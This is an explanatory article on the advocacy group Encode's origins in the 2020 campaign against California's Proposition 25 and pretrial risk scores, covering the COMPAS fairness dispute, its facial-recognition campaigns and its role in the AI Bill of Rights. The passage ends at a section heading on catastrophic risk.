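# How Encode moved from algorithmic justice to frontier AI risk

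## Pretrial risk scores, Proposition 25 and two kinds of concern about AI

Encode is a US advocacy group that works on artificial intelligence policy. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with pretrial risk scores. It first campaigned against biased algorithms and surveillance, and now works mainly on laws for the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

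The ballot measure, Proposition 25, divided people who agreed that cash bail was unjust.

### Cash bail and the law to replace it

A person arrested in California and taken to county jail can get out before trial in two ways. The court, or sometimes the sheriff, can release them on their own recognizance, which means on a promise to come back. Otherwise they can post bail, a financial guarantee that they will appear in court. Each county's trial court keeps a schedule of bail amounts for every crime. In Los Angeles County, bail was $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home, according to *Proposition 25* (2020), a neutral analysis for voters by the state Legislative Analyst's Office.

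A defendant who pays the $20,000 generally gets it back after appearing in court. Defendants without the money can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee, typically no more than 10 percent (up to $2,000 in the forgery case), and the agent guarantees the full sum. People who can raise neither amount, and whom the court won't release on a promise to return, generally stay in jail. Bail agents and their insurers collected about $560 million in fees in 2018.

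Critics object that this system sorts people by how much money they have. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, supporters of the measure cited Kenneth Humphrey, an elderly man accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, who waited in jail for nearly a year because he couldn't pay. The state does not check such ballot arguments for accuracy, but an appeal court had already taken up Humphrey's case. Few people outside the bail business defended the system in principle.

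Senate Bill 10, or SB 10, would have abolished cash bail. The legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it in August 2018. The law was due to take effect on October 1, 2019, but the bail industry campaigned for a referendum, which qualified for the ballot in January 2019. Under the California constitution, this suspended the law until voters decided on it through Proposition 25. They could vote "yes" to put SB 10 into effect or "no" to reject it, so people who wanted to end cash bail but distrusted risk scores had no option that reflected both views. Voters chose "no" in November 2020, after the campaign in which Encode Justice began.

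Both sides included unlikely allies. VentureBeat, a technology news site, listed Governor Gavin Newsom and the Service Employees International Union among the supporters of a "yes" vote. Human Rights Watch and the civil rights organisation NAACP opposed the measure, as did the state Republican Party and the bail companies.

The Public Policy Institute of California found that 49 of the state's 58 counties already used risk scores alongside bail. SB 10 would have required the scores for most people arrested on felony charges and attached legal consequences to the results. A "no" vote left the existing tools in place.

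### From a criminal record to a release decision

A pretrial risk assessment is a scoring tool that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. One widely used algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is simple enough to work out on paper, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all of its points.

The tool uses nine facts: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items about past convictions, missed court dates and time served. Race is not an input. The tool adds up points separately for three outcomes: failure to appear, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. A fact's points for each outcome depend on how strongly the two were associated in past cases. The tool converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and the third to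 a yes-or-no "violence flag".

In a hypothetical case, a man of 21 is arrested for a non-violent felony. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, missed one court date last year and has no charge pending. His points for failure to appear are 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and the total of 3 converts to a score of 4 out of 6. His points for a new arrest are 2 for being under 23, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 3. He gets no violence flag. His new-arrest score would be 2 if he were 23, or 5 if he were still 21 but had another charge pending.

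Those numbers don't settle whether he goes home, because someone still has to decide which scores count as high and what follows from a high one. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research explains that places that adopt the PSA write a local table matching scores to release conditions. Under SB 10, a statewide panel of four specialists in scoring such tools and three judicial officers would have set the lines between low, medium and high risk.

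The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018) set out the consequences. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have left jail within 12 hours without an assessment. Staff would have assessed the rest and had to release those rated low-risk, normally within 24 hours and without asking a judge. Each county's court would have written the rules for medium-risk people. High-risk people had to stay in jail until arraignment, the first court hearing, and a judge could not release them sooner. Staff also could not release certain people whatever their score, including anyone already awaiting trial on another charge.

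At arraignment, however, the judge had to release the defendant without requiring any payment unless the prosecutor filed for detention. If the prosecutor filed, the court had to hold a hearing within days, and the judge could keep the defendant in jail only on clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release would protect the public or secure an appearance in court. Judges still had to give "significant weight" to the risk assessment when deciding on custody until the hearing. A high score combined with, for example, a violent felony conviction in the previous five years created a presumption in favour of detention, which the defence could try to rebut.

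Under the text of SB 10, the score could decide almost by itself whether a person stayed in custody for the first day or so, before arraignment. After that, a judge would decide, with the score in the file. Vice (2020) told readers that a high enough score would put a defendant in jail with no chance to buy a way out, which was true only of the period before arraignment. The slogans in the voter guide were also only partly right. Opponents warned of "computer-based profiling" that would determine who went free, and supporters answered that judges, not algorithms, make the decisions.

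It is harder to know how judges would have used the score. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch told Vice that judges rarely overrule a tool that recommends detention and often overrule one that recommends release. If that held across the state, the score would tend to increase detention and do little to increase release. Even the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which holds the rights to the PSA and applauded the end of money bail, worried that the bill gave prosecutors and judges too much room to seek detention. But the Legislative Analyst's Office expected the measure to reduce jail populations overall, and the California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25’s Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* forecast that more people would be released before arraignment. A voter could accept both forecasts and still object to which people would remain in jail.

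### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the support for that objection came from a study of a different tool in a different state. That tool, COMPAS, is a commercial product of equivant, then called Northpointe. Its questionnaire has 137 items, including some about friends' arrests and whether a hungry person has a right to steal, though equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says most of the items are not used in the risk score.

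ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the tool's predictions with what happened afterwards. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people scored at the pretrial stage, and matched them to public criminal records. It calculated error rates from the 7,214 defendants it could follow for two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

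Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. These are its false-positive rates. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48 percent of those who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants who reoffended.

Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing regardless of who receives it. COMPAS came close to that standard. According to ProPublica's own figures, 63 percent of the Black defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend, compared with 59 percent of the white defendants rated higher risk.

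Both sides' calculations were correct. An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 will reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 300 will. The tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
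| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

In both groups, six in ten people the tool flags go on to reoffend, so a judge can read a flag the same way in either group. But among people who would not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 40 percent in the first group and 17 percent in the second. This gap arises without any tampering, because the first group contains more reoffenders. The tool flags more people in that group, and 40 percent of those flags are mistakes, so there are more mistakes spread over fewer people who would not reoffend.

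Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, turned this into a general rule:

False-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (the false-negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If two groups differ in p and the tool has the same PPV for both, its false-positive and false-negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. In the Broward data p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so at least one error rate had to differ at any cut-off that gave both groups the same PPV.

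Making the false-positive rates equal would shift the unfairness to another measure. In the invented example, if the first group's rate were lowered to 17 percent and six in ten of those flagged still reoffended, the tool would catch only about 26 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60 percent of the second group's.

Kleinberg and colleagues reached a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. Suppose that scores are accurate on average in each group, that reoffenders average the same score y in both groups, and that non-reoffenders average the same score x. If a group's rate of reoffending is p, accuracy requires its average score to equal p, so x(1 − p) + yp = p. When p differs between the groups, the equation holds for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

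There is no mathematical way to choose between the two tests, and Chouldechova wrote explicitly that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. For bail, there is a good case for focusing on false positives, because the person wrongly rated high-risk is held in jail. SB 10 required tools to be accurate and to "minimize bias" but didn't specify which test to use, and VentureBeat pointed out on election day that nobody yet knew which measure of fairness the state would apply.

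Neither test accounts for the fact that every figure above counts arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what the person does. Bernard Harcourt, a law professor at Columbia, told Vice that the tools end up "predicting policing". If officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in p comes from the policing, and a score that passes Northpointe's test will reproduce that part.

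The Broward study has limits as evidence about California. ProPublica did not analyse the COMPAS score for failure to appear, which is half of what a bail decision is about, and its two-year window may run well past the end of a case. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported a problem in how ProPublica had built its two-year samples, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The direction of the racial gap seems more reliable. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, researchers at Dartmouth put the false-positive rates at 40 percent for Black defendants and 25.4 percent for white defendants in 2018. The tool was also mediocre for everyone. Given two defendants, one of whom reoffended sooner, it ranked them correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

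### Present harms and catastrophic risk

The fight over risk scores is part of what campaigners call algorithmic justice, the effort to prevent automated systems already in use from causing discrimination, surveillance and loss of rights. Encode's present work on frontier models starts from a different concern, catastrophic risk, which means mass-scale harm from AI, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define it by the developer's revenue and by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model.

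Bad bail scores harm people one at a time, and they harm some groups more than others. A catastrophe of the kind that frontier AI laws address would harm very large numbers of people at once, including people who had never dealt with an AI system.

The evidence differs even more. ProPublica could request the scores, wait for the outcomes and count the mistakes, and its critics could download the same data and dispute its analysis. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the case for concern rests on tests of what models can do, smaller incidents, and expert judgement about where growing capabilities lead. Sceptics can fairly call that speculative. People who take the risk seriously answer that data like Broward County's would exist only after the disaster.

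EFF wanted the public to know what data goes into a pretrial tool and defendants to have a way to appeal. Other groups wanted courts to stop using the tools, which is practical when a judge can decide without one. The public body that uses the system would have to meet most of these demands. Under proposals on catastrophic risk, the handful of companies that build frontier models would typically test for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both sets of proposals include disclosure and outside audits.

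## The 2020 campaign that started Encode Justice

Around 2019, Sneha Revanur, a high-school student in San Jose, came across ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk score. She called it "a very rude awakening" in Metz's 2021 CNN story, *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*. She particularly remembered that the score's false-positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

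In 2020 Revanur decided to oppose Proposition 25, which would have made tools of this kind mandatory across California. Encode Justice dates its launch to July of that year. She was a sophomore at Evergreen Valley High School, according to *Encode Justice for Safe and Equitable AI*, and she recruited classmates and students from nearby schools for what they meant to be a single-issue campaign. Metz counted 15 other volunteers, all teenagers, most of whom Revanur knew through school.

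Metz also pointed out that the risk-assessment software then used in the United States was not known to use AI, and the tool the group first campaigned against was more like a checklist than a chatbot.

### Joining a campaign already under way

The volunteers held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters. Just over a year after the founding, Revanur described much the same work to Mic for *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*. Neither outlet gave dates or titles for the events and articles, or said how many voters the students reached.

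On October 12, 2020, three weeks before the election, the JusticeLA coalition announced its opposition to the measure in a statement that Human Rights Watch published as *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020). Encode Justice is one of the 23 organisations listed as signatories.

Accounts disagree about the order of events. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*, from June 2021, says Revanur founded the group after joining a successful campaign, which would put the founding after the vote. The signature shows that the group clearly existed before then. But she may well have joined the wider campaign first, since The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, a profile in her college newspaper, also says she started out as a volunteer.

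A lawyer filed the referendum against SB 10 on August 29, 2018, the day after the governor signed the law, and supporters of the referendum had submitted 576,822 signatures by that November, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)*.

The argument about algorithms was also circulating before the students took it up. In June, a former state legislator made it in a CalMatters opinion piece, *Referendum on SB 10* (2020). On July 29, Human Rights Watch urged a "no" vote in *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020), partly because it considered the tools racially biased. By October 22, the idea was familiar enough that the headline of Duara's *Replacing cash bail* (2020) included the word "robopocalypse".

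### Allies, opponents and money

The organisations that signed with Encode Justice also wanted to end cash bail, but they opposed SB 10 for several reasons besides its use of algorithms. They accused the bill's author, Senator Bob Hertzberg, of replacing it days before the 2018 vote with a different bill that he had worked out with judges and law enforcement. They objected to giving probation departments more money to supervise people awaiting trial. They also warned that judges would gain "practically unlimited power" to detain people, which was an exaggeration because SB 10 required a hearing and set a standard of proof.

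Silicon Valley De-Bug, a San Jose community group that also signed, shared Harcourt's objection that the scores reflect patterns of policing. The Bail Project, a charity that uses donations to bail people out, called SB 10 a cure worse than the problem.

These groups took the same side as the bail companies they hoped to put out of business. Human Rights Watch had said in January 2019 that it would neither join the bail industry's effort nor fight for SB 10, but by July 2020 it was urging people to vote the same way as the industry. The California Peace Officers' Association wanted that vote too. Symon (2020) remarked in *Proposition 25 Fails At Polls* that some of these allies had opposed one another during the George Floyd protests only months earlier.

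Many people who thought cash bail was unjust voted "yes". The League of Women Voters of California and the Western Center on Law and Poverty supported the measure. Public defenders were divided. Their statewide association backed it, but the union of Los Angeles County public defenders signed the JusticeLA statement. The Southern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the measure, and the Northern California branch was neutral. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the former hedge fund manager John Arnold, complained in *Support Continues to Build for California's Prop 25* that civil rights groups on the other side were rejecting a good measure because it wasn't perfect.

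Students disagreed too. On September 16, Fisher (2020) argued against Encode Justice's position in *Vote yes on Proposition 25 to replace the cash bail system*, published on the *Los Angeles Times* site for high-school writers. She began with Kalief Browder, who was accused of stealing a backpack at 16 and went to jail because his family could not pay his bail.

After the election, Hertzberg told Local News Matters that the split was between people who had gone through the hard compromises of 2017 and 2018 and doubters who arrived in 2020. His account fits Encode Justice, which did not exist in 2018, but not Human Rights Watch or the ACLU of California, which had both opposed the bill in the legislature.

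Ballotpedia compiled the contributions from the state's campaign-finance filings:

| Committee | Position | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on Prop 25 | For | $15.30 million |
| No on Prop 25, sponsored by the bail industry's trade association | Against | $10.74 million |
| Citizens for Equal Justice for All | Against | $0.30 million |
| Committee Against Pretrial Racism | Against | $0.23 million |

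Arnold, whose foundation holds the rights to the PSA, gave $5 million to the "yes" campaign. Former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and his wife Connie each gave it $3 million. Triton Management Services, the parent company of Aladdin Bail Bonds, was the largest donor to the "no" campaign, giving $3.29 million.

Of the committees on the "no" side, the Committee Against Pretrial Racism was closest in outlook to the groups Encode Justice had signed with, and it raised about 2 percent of that side's money. Encode Justice had no committee of its own in the filings. Revanur told Metz in 2021 that the group had worked "without much financial capital", and the only grant Metz specified was $5,000.

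### How much the students contributed

Voters rejected Proposition 25 by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, or 56.4 percent to 43.6 percent. Encode Justice later wrote on its website that, in coalition with other California groups, it "helped defeat" the measure by a 13 percent margin. The margin is right, at 12.8 percentage points, but it is harder to check whether the group contributed to the defeat.

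The evidence that the campaign affected the vote consists of the activities Revanur described and the signature on the JusticeLA statement. About 1.06 million people would have had to vote "yes" instead of "no" to reverse the result. The 16 students would each have had to win over about 66,000 voters to decide the election by themselves. Encode Justice never claimed to have done that. With a margin this large, town halls and phone calls by a group of this size could have made little difference to the outcome.

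Much larger forces also influenced the vote, and some of them worked in the measure's favor. The "yes" campaign raised more money than the "no" campaign. Ballotpedia found nine newspaper endorsements for the measure and none against it. The nine included a joint endorsement from the *Mercury News*, San Jose's paper, and the *East Bay Times*.

Yet public support was already weak before Encode Justice began. In September 2019, ten months earlier, a poll by the Institute of Governmental Studies at UC Berkeley put "yes" at 39 percent and "no" at 32 percent, with 29 percent undecided. On election day, the "yes" share was about 5 points higher than in that poll and the "no" share about 24 points higher. The simplest reading is that most undecided voters voted "no", but a single poll can't show when they decided or who persuaded them.

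Supporters of the measure blamed the split among civil rights groups, confusing ballot language, a year of controversy over the algorithms, and the measure's place at the bottom of a long ballot, where tired voters tend to skip a question or vote "no", Local News Matters reported three days after the vote. The official count gives little sign that many people skipped it. Based on the totals in the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020), about 6.7 percent of those who cast a ballot left Proposition 25 blank, compared with 5.5 percent for Proposition 14, the first of the twelve measures. Fatigue could still have produced some "no" votes.

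The controversy over algorithms is the explanation that best supports the students' claim. The ballot title described a system "based on public safety and flight risk" and didn't mention algorithms, so voters had to learn about them elsewhere. They could hear about them from students over the phone, but also from the official voter guide, in which opponents attacked "computer-generated predictive modeling", and from the bail industry's committee, whose spokesman, Jeff Clayton, warned of "racially-biased computer algorithms". The result doesn't show the effect of volunteers separately from that of a $10.7 million campaign making the same argument.

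The regional results don't show the effect of the students' work either. The measure passed in the Bay Area, where their school is, and failed in almost every other part of the state, including Los Angeles County. That doesn't suggest strong local influence, but the Bay Area is also among the most liberal parts of California, and the students may have been phoning voters anywhere.

The vote among their peers doesn't help much either. In a mock election in schools, pupils backed Proposition 25 by 65.4 percent to 34.6 percent, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Results* (2020). But they voted "yes" on all twelve measures, so the result doesn't show that Encode Justice failed to persuade its own generation.

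Symon reported a post in which the "no" campaign celebrated a grassroots victory, while a fundraiser for the "yes" side attributed the result to the power of the bail industry. Neither Symon nor Local News Matters mentioned the students. Encode Justice took part in a winning coalition, so "helped" is a fair description of its work. But there is very little evidence that the group caused the measure's defeat, which would almost certainly have happened without it.

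### What the "no" vote left in place

The defeat kept cash bail in place. It also left the existing risk tools in use in most counties, as EFF noted in its review of the year.

Opponents of cash bail had anticipated the first problem. The closest thing to an answer from the students at the time is the coalition statement that Encode Justice signed. The coalition wrote that it "vehemently opposes" money bail but would not accept giving law enforcement more power and funding in order to end it. It argued that a "no" vote would clear the way for a better law. Under the law it wanted, courts could keep people in jail before trial only if they were accused of the most serious crimes and proven to be a known threat to someone, and only after a full hearing. Community organisations would support everyone else, and courts would not use risk tools.

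That last demand would have dealt with the existing tools only if the legislature later passed such a law. The coalition offered no interim plan for them in the statement, and Revanur didn't raise the subject in the interviews that Metz and Mic published.

Some opponents could point to more immediate alternatives. Knock LA's *Prop 25 is Not Justice* listed a Los Angeles County ballot measure that included pretrial reforms, donation-funded groups that were already getting people out of jail, and the Humphrey case, which could force courts setting bail to consider what a defendant can afford. None of these would have abolished cash bail statewide, as SB 10 would have.

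The most serious doubt came from the ACLU of Northern California, which shared the coalition's aims and had opposed the final version of SB 10 in the legislature. In its *Statement on Prop. 25*, it said neither result would create a fair system and warned that repeal could make it much harder to pass a law against commercial bail in the future. The students and their allies were betting that a better law would follow, but in the meantime people who couldn't afford bail would stay in jail.

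Revanur took the result as encouragement. She told Metz that she realised after the vote that the group was dealing with a "twenty-first-century civil rights challenge" larger than one ballot measure. She told Mic that the issue went beyond California and criminal justice, and that algorithms could also become "tools of oppression" in health care, voting rights and employment.

In a text on its website written after July 2023, Encode Justice gave a different list of the issues it had kept going to address: surveillance, disinformation, democratic erosion and "potential catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk does not appear in either of the earlier interviews.

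## The algorithmic-justice agenda of 2021 and 2022

After Proposition 25 was defeated, Encode Justice built its next agenda around a sentence on its homepage: "Algorithms are being used as tools of oppression." Mic quoted that sentence in the fullest account of the group's thinking in these years. Wikipedia dates the article to 2024, but InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, dates it to December 23, 2021, and Mic filed the lead image under the previous day's date. The article's contents also fit 2021, since it described the group as just over a year old and gave the same membership figures that Metz had reported that September.

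### What the slogan covered

Revanur objected to what she called "technochauvinism", the belief that technology can solve every problem. In her view, people trust algorithms because they assume engineering is neutral. An employer or police force can then repeat old discrimination through software, and the people affected find the software's decisions harder to challenge because they look objective. She said in a 2021 podcast interview, The Good Robot's *How Youth Activism is Shaking Up AI with Sneha Revanur*, that algorithms often "just automate existing discrimination".

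This reasoning let the group use one slogan for many fields. In health care, Mic cited a 2019 study of a widely used algorithm that put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients for extra care. In employment, Revanur cited hiring software biased against women. In housing, the group's education director taught students how a computer model could undervalue Black homes, according to BusinessLIVE's *US youth activists fight for ‘algorithmic justice’* (2021).

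Voting was the weakest fit. Alexandra Raphling, a high-school senior who edited the group's blog, told Mic that people in power could use surveillance to stop others from voting. She was warning about what officials might do, whereas the health-care study had measured something already happening.

The cases also had different causes. Raphling blamed software engineers, whom she described as mostly privileged white and Asian men, for building their prejudices into their products. That may explain some failures, but not the unequal error rates in the COMPAS dispute, which can arise no matter who writes the code.

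The students didn't oppose algorithms as such. Damilola Awofisayo, the group's director of external affairs, stressed that they were "tools" that people could use for good or evil. Revanur gave The Good Robot two examples of good uses: software that removes references to race to make sentencing fairer, and algorithms that estimate how likely a judge is to violate defendants' rights.

### The case for banning facial recognition

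By 2021 the group's main target was facial recognition, software that identifies a person in an image by comparing their face with stored photographs. The students had two objections to it, which Revanur summarized for Mic: "[These algorithms] are dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not."

Inaccurate face recognition software is dangerous because it misidentifies some people more often than others. In February 2021, the ACLU of Minnesota campaigned for a ban in Minneapolis and cited error rates as high as 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women and below 1 percent for light-skinned men. Those rates, like the 2019 study of Amazon's software that Mic mentioned, concern programs that guess whether a face is male or female. Police use face recognition to match a face to a name, so the figures don't show how often they get a false match. But false matches had clearly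 done harm. *Community Organizations Urge Congress to Halt Government Use of Face Recognition Technology* (ACLU, 2021) named three Black men whom police had wrongfully arrested after using the technology.

Awofisayo told Metz that at a summer camp before her sophomore year of high school, the software wrongly matched a video of her with a picture of someone else, and she received an ID card showing another camper's face. She told Mic that she missed the first week of the program as a result. Both accounts depend on her recollection, and one incident can't show whether race or sex contributed to the error. At the time, she thought it could have happened to anybody.

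Her experience is a good argument for better software, because an accurate system would have given her the right card. If unequal errors are the only problem, a company can train its product on a wider range of faces and publish error rates for each group, and a police department can require an officer to check every match. A legislator might still suspend the technology while it is unreliable, but would have no reason to keep the suspension once the technology passed the tests.

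The second objection gets stronger as the software improves, because a network of cameras that recognises everyone correctly would give officials a reliable record of where people go and whom they meet. Axios' *Minneapolis bans police from using facial recognition tech* (2021) reported that opponents in the city warned police could use the technology to watch activists. Raphling told Mic that surveillance would violate civil liberties even with "perfect algorithmic neutrality". Passing an accuracy test would not resolve that objection, so the students wanted a federal ban on government use.

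The students probably took some of this argument from older civil-liberties groups. The ACLU of Minnesota was already objecting to the technology "regardless of accuracy" in February 2021. That September, Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, which was working with the students, called face surveillance "dangerous when it works—and when it doesn't". Revanur's version appeared in Mic three months later.

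The argument is strongest against continuous tracking and weaker against a detective trying to identify a suspect from one photograph. Minneapolis police said they could use facial recognition within privacy laws, Smart Cities Dive reported. Raphling answered that people in power can easily abuse such tools once they have them. Whether that justifies a complete ban depends on how far one trusts warrants and courts to restrain the police. A ban on government use might not have helped Awofisayo if a private organisation ran the camp.

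### Lobbying and teaching

In December 2021, Mic described Stand Up to Surveillance as one of the group's new campaigns. Its members wanted the federal ban and also wanted to teach people how common surveillance already was.

The group had been working towards the same end for months. By June its members had lobbied in Washington for a national ban, and volunteers were holding weekend phone banks to press officials on particular policies. In September it joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement, another youth group, in a week of action. Students contacted state legislators and posted videos in support of a bill to regulate face surveillance. Their partners had a local example in a Massachusetts high school, one of more than 50 educational institutions that had tested or adopted software from Clearview AI, a company that had collected billions of photographs from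 social media and the web.

The Massachusetts bill was less strict than the federal ban the students wanted. It would have stopped government agencies from tracking people in schools, libraries, parks and other public places. But police could still have run a facial recognition search with a warrant, or without one in an emergency.

Encode Justice later wrote on its website that it had "spearheaded advocacy efforts for more than 10 pieces of federal legislation", but it did not name them. Two bills from 2021 and 2022 are consistent with the record of its work, though neither became law in the Congress that considered it.

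The first is the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in June 2021. It matches the ban the students were lobbying for that month, although neither BusinessLIVE nor Mic named the bill. Fight for the Future's *Massive coalition throws weight behind reintroduced facial recognition ban bill* (2023) reports that supporters had to introduce it again in March 2023. Dozens of rights organisations endorsed the new version, so "spearheaded" is a strong word for one youth group's role.

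The second is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have required companies to be more open about their automated decision systems. Revanur backed it in *Time to act now on AI Bill of Rights*, a July 2022 opinion piece in The Hill that she wrote with Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). They also suggested a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

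Much of the group's other work took place in classrooms. Vidya Bharadwaj, its education director, emailed high-school teachers offering to present to their students over Zoom. The curriculum had separate lessons on AI in policing, health care and hiring, and another on climate change. Members also taught at libraries, conferences and hackathons. Bharadwaj gave talks on how social media algorithms keep users hooked and can spread misinformation. By June 2021 the group was also starting to look at software that monitors students during tests or is meant to predict which of them will be violent.

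That month, Bharadwaj estimated that the presentations had reached more than 3,000 students in four months. In September, Revanur told Metz the total was just over 3,000, which would mean little growth over the summer. InfluenceWatch cited a figure of more than 15,000 from the group's website as of April 2023, and Encode Justice later claimed more than 20,000. These are the group's own attendance figures, and they don't show how much the students learned.

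### Three city ordinances

Encode Justice also wrote that it had "contributed to the passage" of local ordinances restricting surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. The evidence for this claim differs by city.

In Minneapolis the group did take part, speaking against facial recognition at a public hearing, according to Metz. She also wrote that the hearing "resulted in" the city's ban, but that gives one event too much credit. According to the council record of *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (2021), council member Steve Fletcher gave notice of the measure in October 2020, and the hearing on February 10, 2021, came two days before the final vote. Minnesota Daily's *Minneapolis City Council unanimously votes yes on facial recognition technology ban* described Fletcher as the leader of the effort, with support from the ACLU of Minnesota. Eighteen organisations signed an open letter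 for the ban, and Encode Justice was not among the seven that the ACLU named when announcing it. The students contributed by testifying, but their testimony is unlikely to have decided a unanimous vote.

The New Orleans claim is much harder to support. A council member had introduced that ordinance by early July 2020, the month Encode Justice began, and the ACLU of Louisiana reported that a local coalition, Eye on Surveillance, welcomed it. The council passed a ban later that year that also covered predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition legislation rolls on in New Orleans and Oakland*. Edith Romero, an organiser with the coalition, told Vogel in *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance* that it had "campaigned for and passed" the ban. Student volunteers may have made calls or sent emails, but neither Metz nor BusinessLIVE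 mentioned any work in New Orleans.

The New Orleans ban didn't last in its original form either. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition when investigating violent crimes, as POLICE Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported. The ACLU of Louisiana said both the police and the sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that the change would reduce violence. At least a year later, Encode Justice still listed the city among its successes without mentioning the reversal.

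It isn't clear which ordinance the group meant in Seattle's case. The ACLU's June 2021 list of places that had prohibited police use of facial recognition includes King County, where Seattle is, but not the city. The group might have meant the county's ban or a separate Seattle ordinance on surveillance. BusinessLIVE reported that the group was involved with a privacy bill in Washington State, which suggests it did some work in the area but doesn't show that it had a role in a Seattle ordinance.

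### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The most prestigious claim on the website is that Encode Justice "helped shape" the White House's Bill of Rights for an Automated Society. The Office of Science and Technology Policy began work on it in 2021 and published it in October 2022 as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It has five principles:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
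- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- access to a human alternative

In a passage quoted by the privacy group EPIC, the office stated that the document created no enforceable legal right.

The best evidence for the claim comes from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Listening to the American People*, an appendix to its Blueprint, lists Encode Justice among the organisations that took part in meetings with the office. The list also includes Microsoft, Meta and DeepMind. Some of the meetings were for ideas about the Blueprint and others were for general context, but the office didn't say which kind each organisation attended. No one from Encode Justice was on the six expert panels. The group also isn't listed among those that answered the office's formal request for information on biometric technologies, although its main campaign was about facial recognition.

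Its other involvement was public support. In May 2022 Encode Justice endorsed a statement in CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that asked the office to finish the document. In their July article, Revanur and Rotenberg wrote that their organisations had "actively participated" in the process, and they urged the Senate to press the office's next director to publish the result. Revanur also signed a CAIDP letter in October, but it came too late to influence the Blueprint, which the White House released while CAIDP was still collecting signatures.

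Encode Justice therefore had access to the people writing the Blueprint, and it campaigned for them to publish it. It is unknown whether the group changed the text. The ideas that Revanur and Rotenberg praised in July, including audits and freedom from pervasive surveillance, had come from the office itself the year before. Revanur said the published Blueprint was limited in its ability to address private-sector harms and that its promise depended on enforcement, according to Malwarebytes' *White House unveils Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

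### Was catastrophic risk on the agenda?

Catastrophic risk doesn't appear in any of these interviews, articles and statements from 2021 and 2022. In *About Me*, an undated early profile, Revanur described the group's concerns as "bias, discrimination, and surveillance". InfluenceWatch, citing the website as of May 2021, listed the group's areas of work as criminal justice, policing and surveillance, health care, education and immigration.

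The July 2022 article comes closest to the later agenda. Revanur and Rotenberg quoted a warning from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell about companies racing to deploy "larger and larger models" without enough safeguards. But the harms Revanur and Rotenberg themselves described were wrongful arrests, barriers to medical care, extremism, suicidal thoughts among young people and the carbon footprint of AI development. They didn't mention AI-assisted weapons or a loss of human control.

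Private conversations may have gone further than these public documents. But Revanur had a chance to raise the subject when The Good Robot asked her which future harms other organisations had missed. She replied that she didn't expect any "radically new harms", only worse forms of those already visible. Her example was facial recognition, which had led to three wrongful arrests in the United States and which she feared would lead to wrongful convictions.

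## How catastrophic risk entered the agenda in 2023 and 2024

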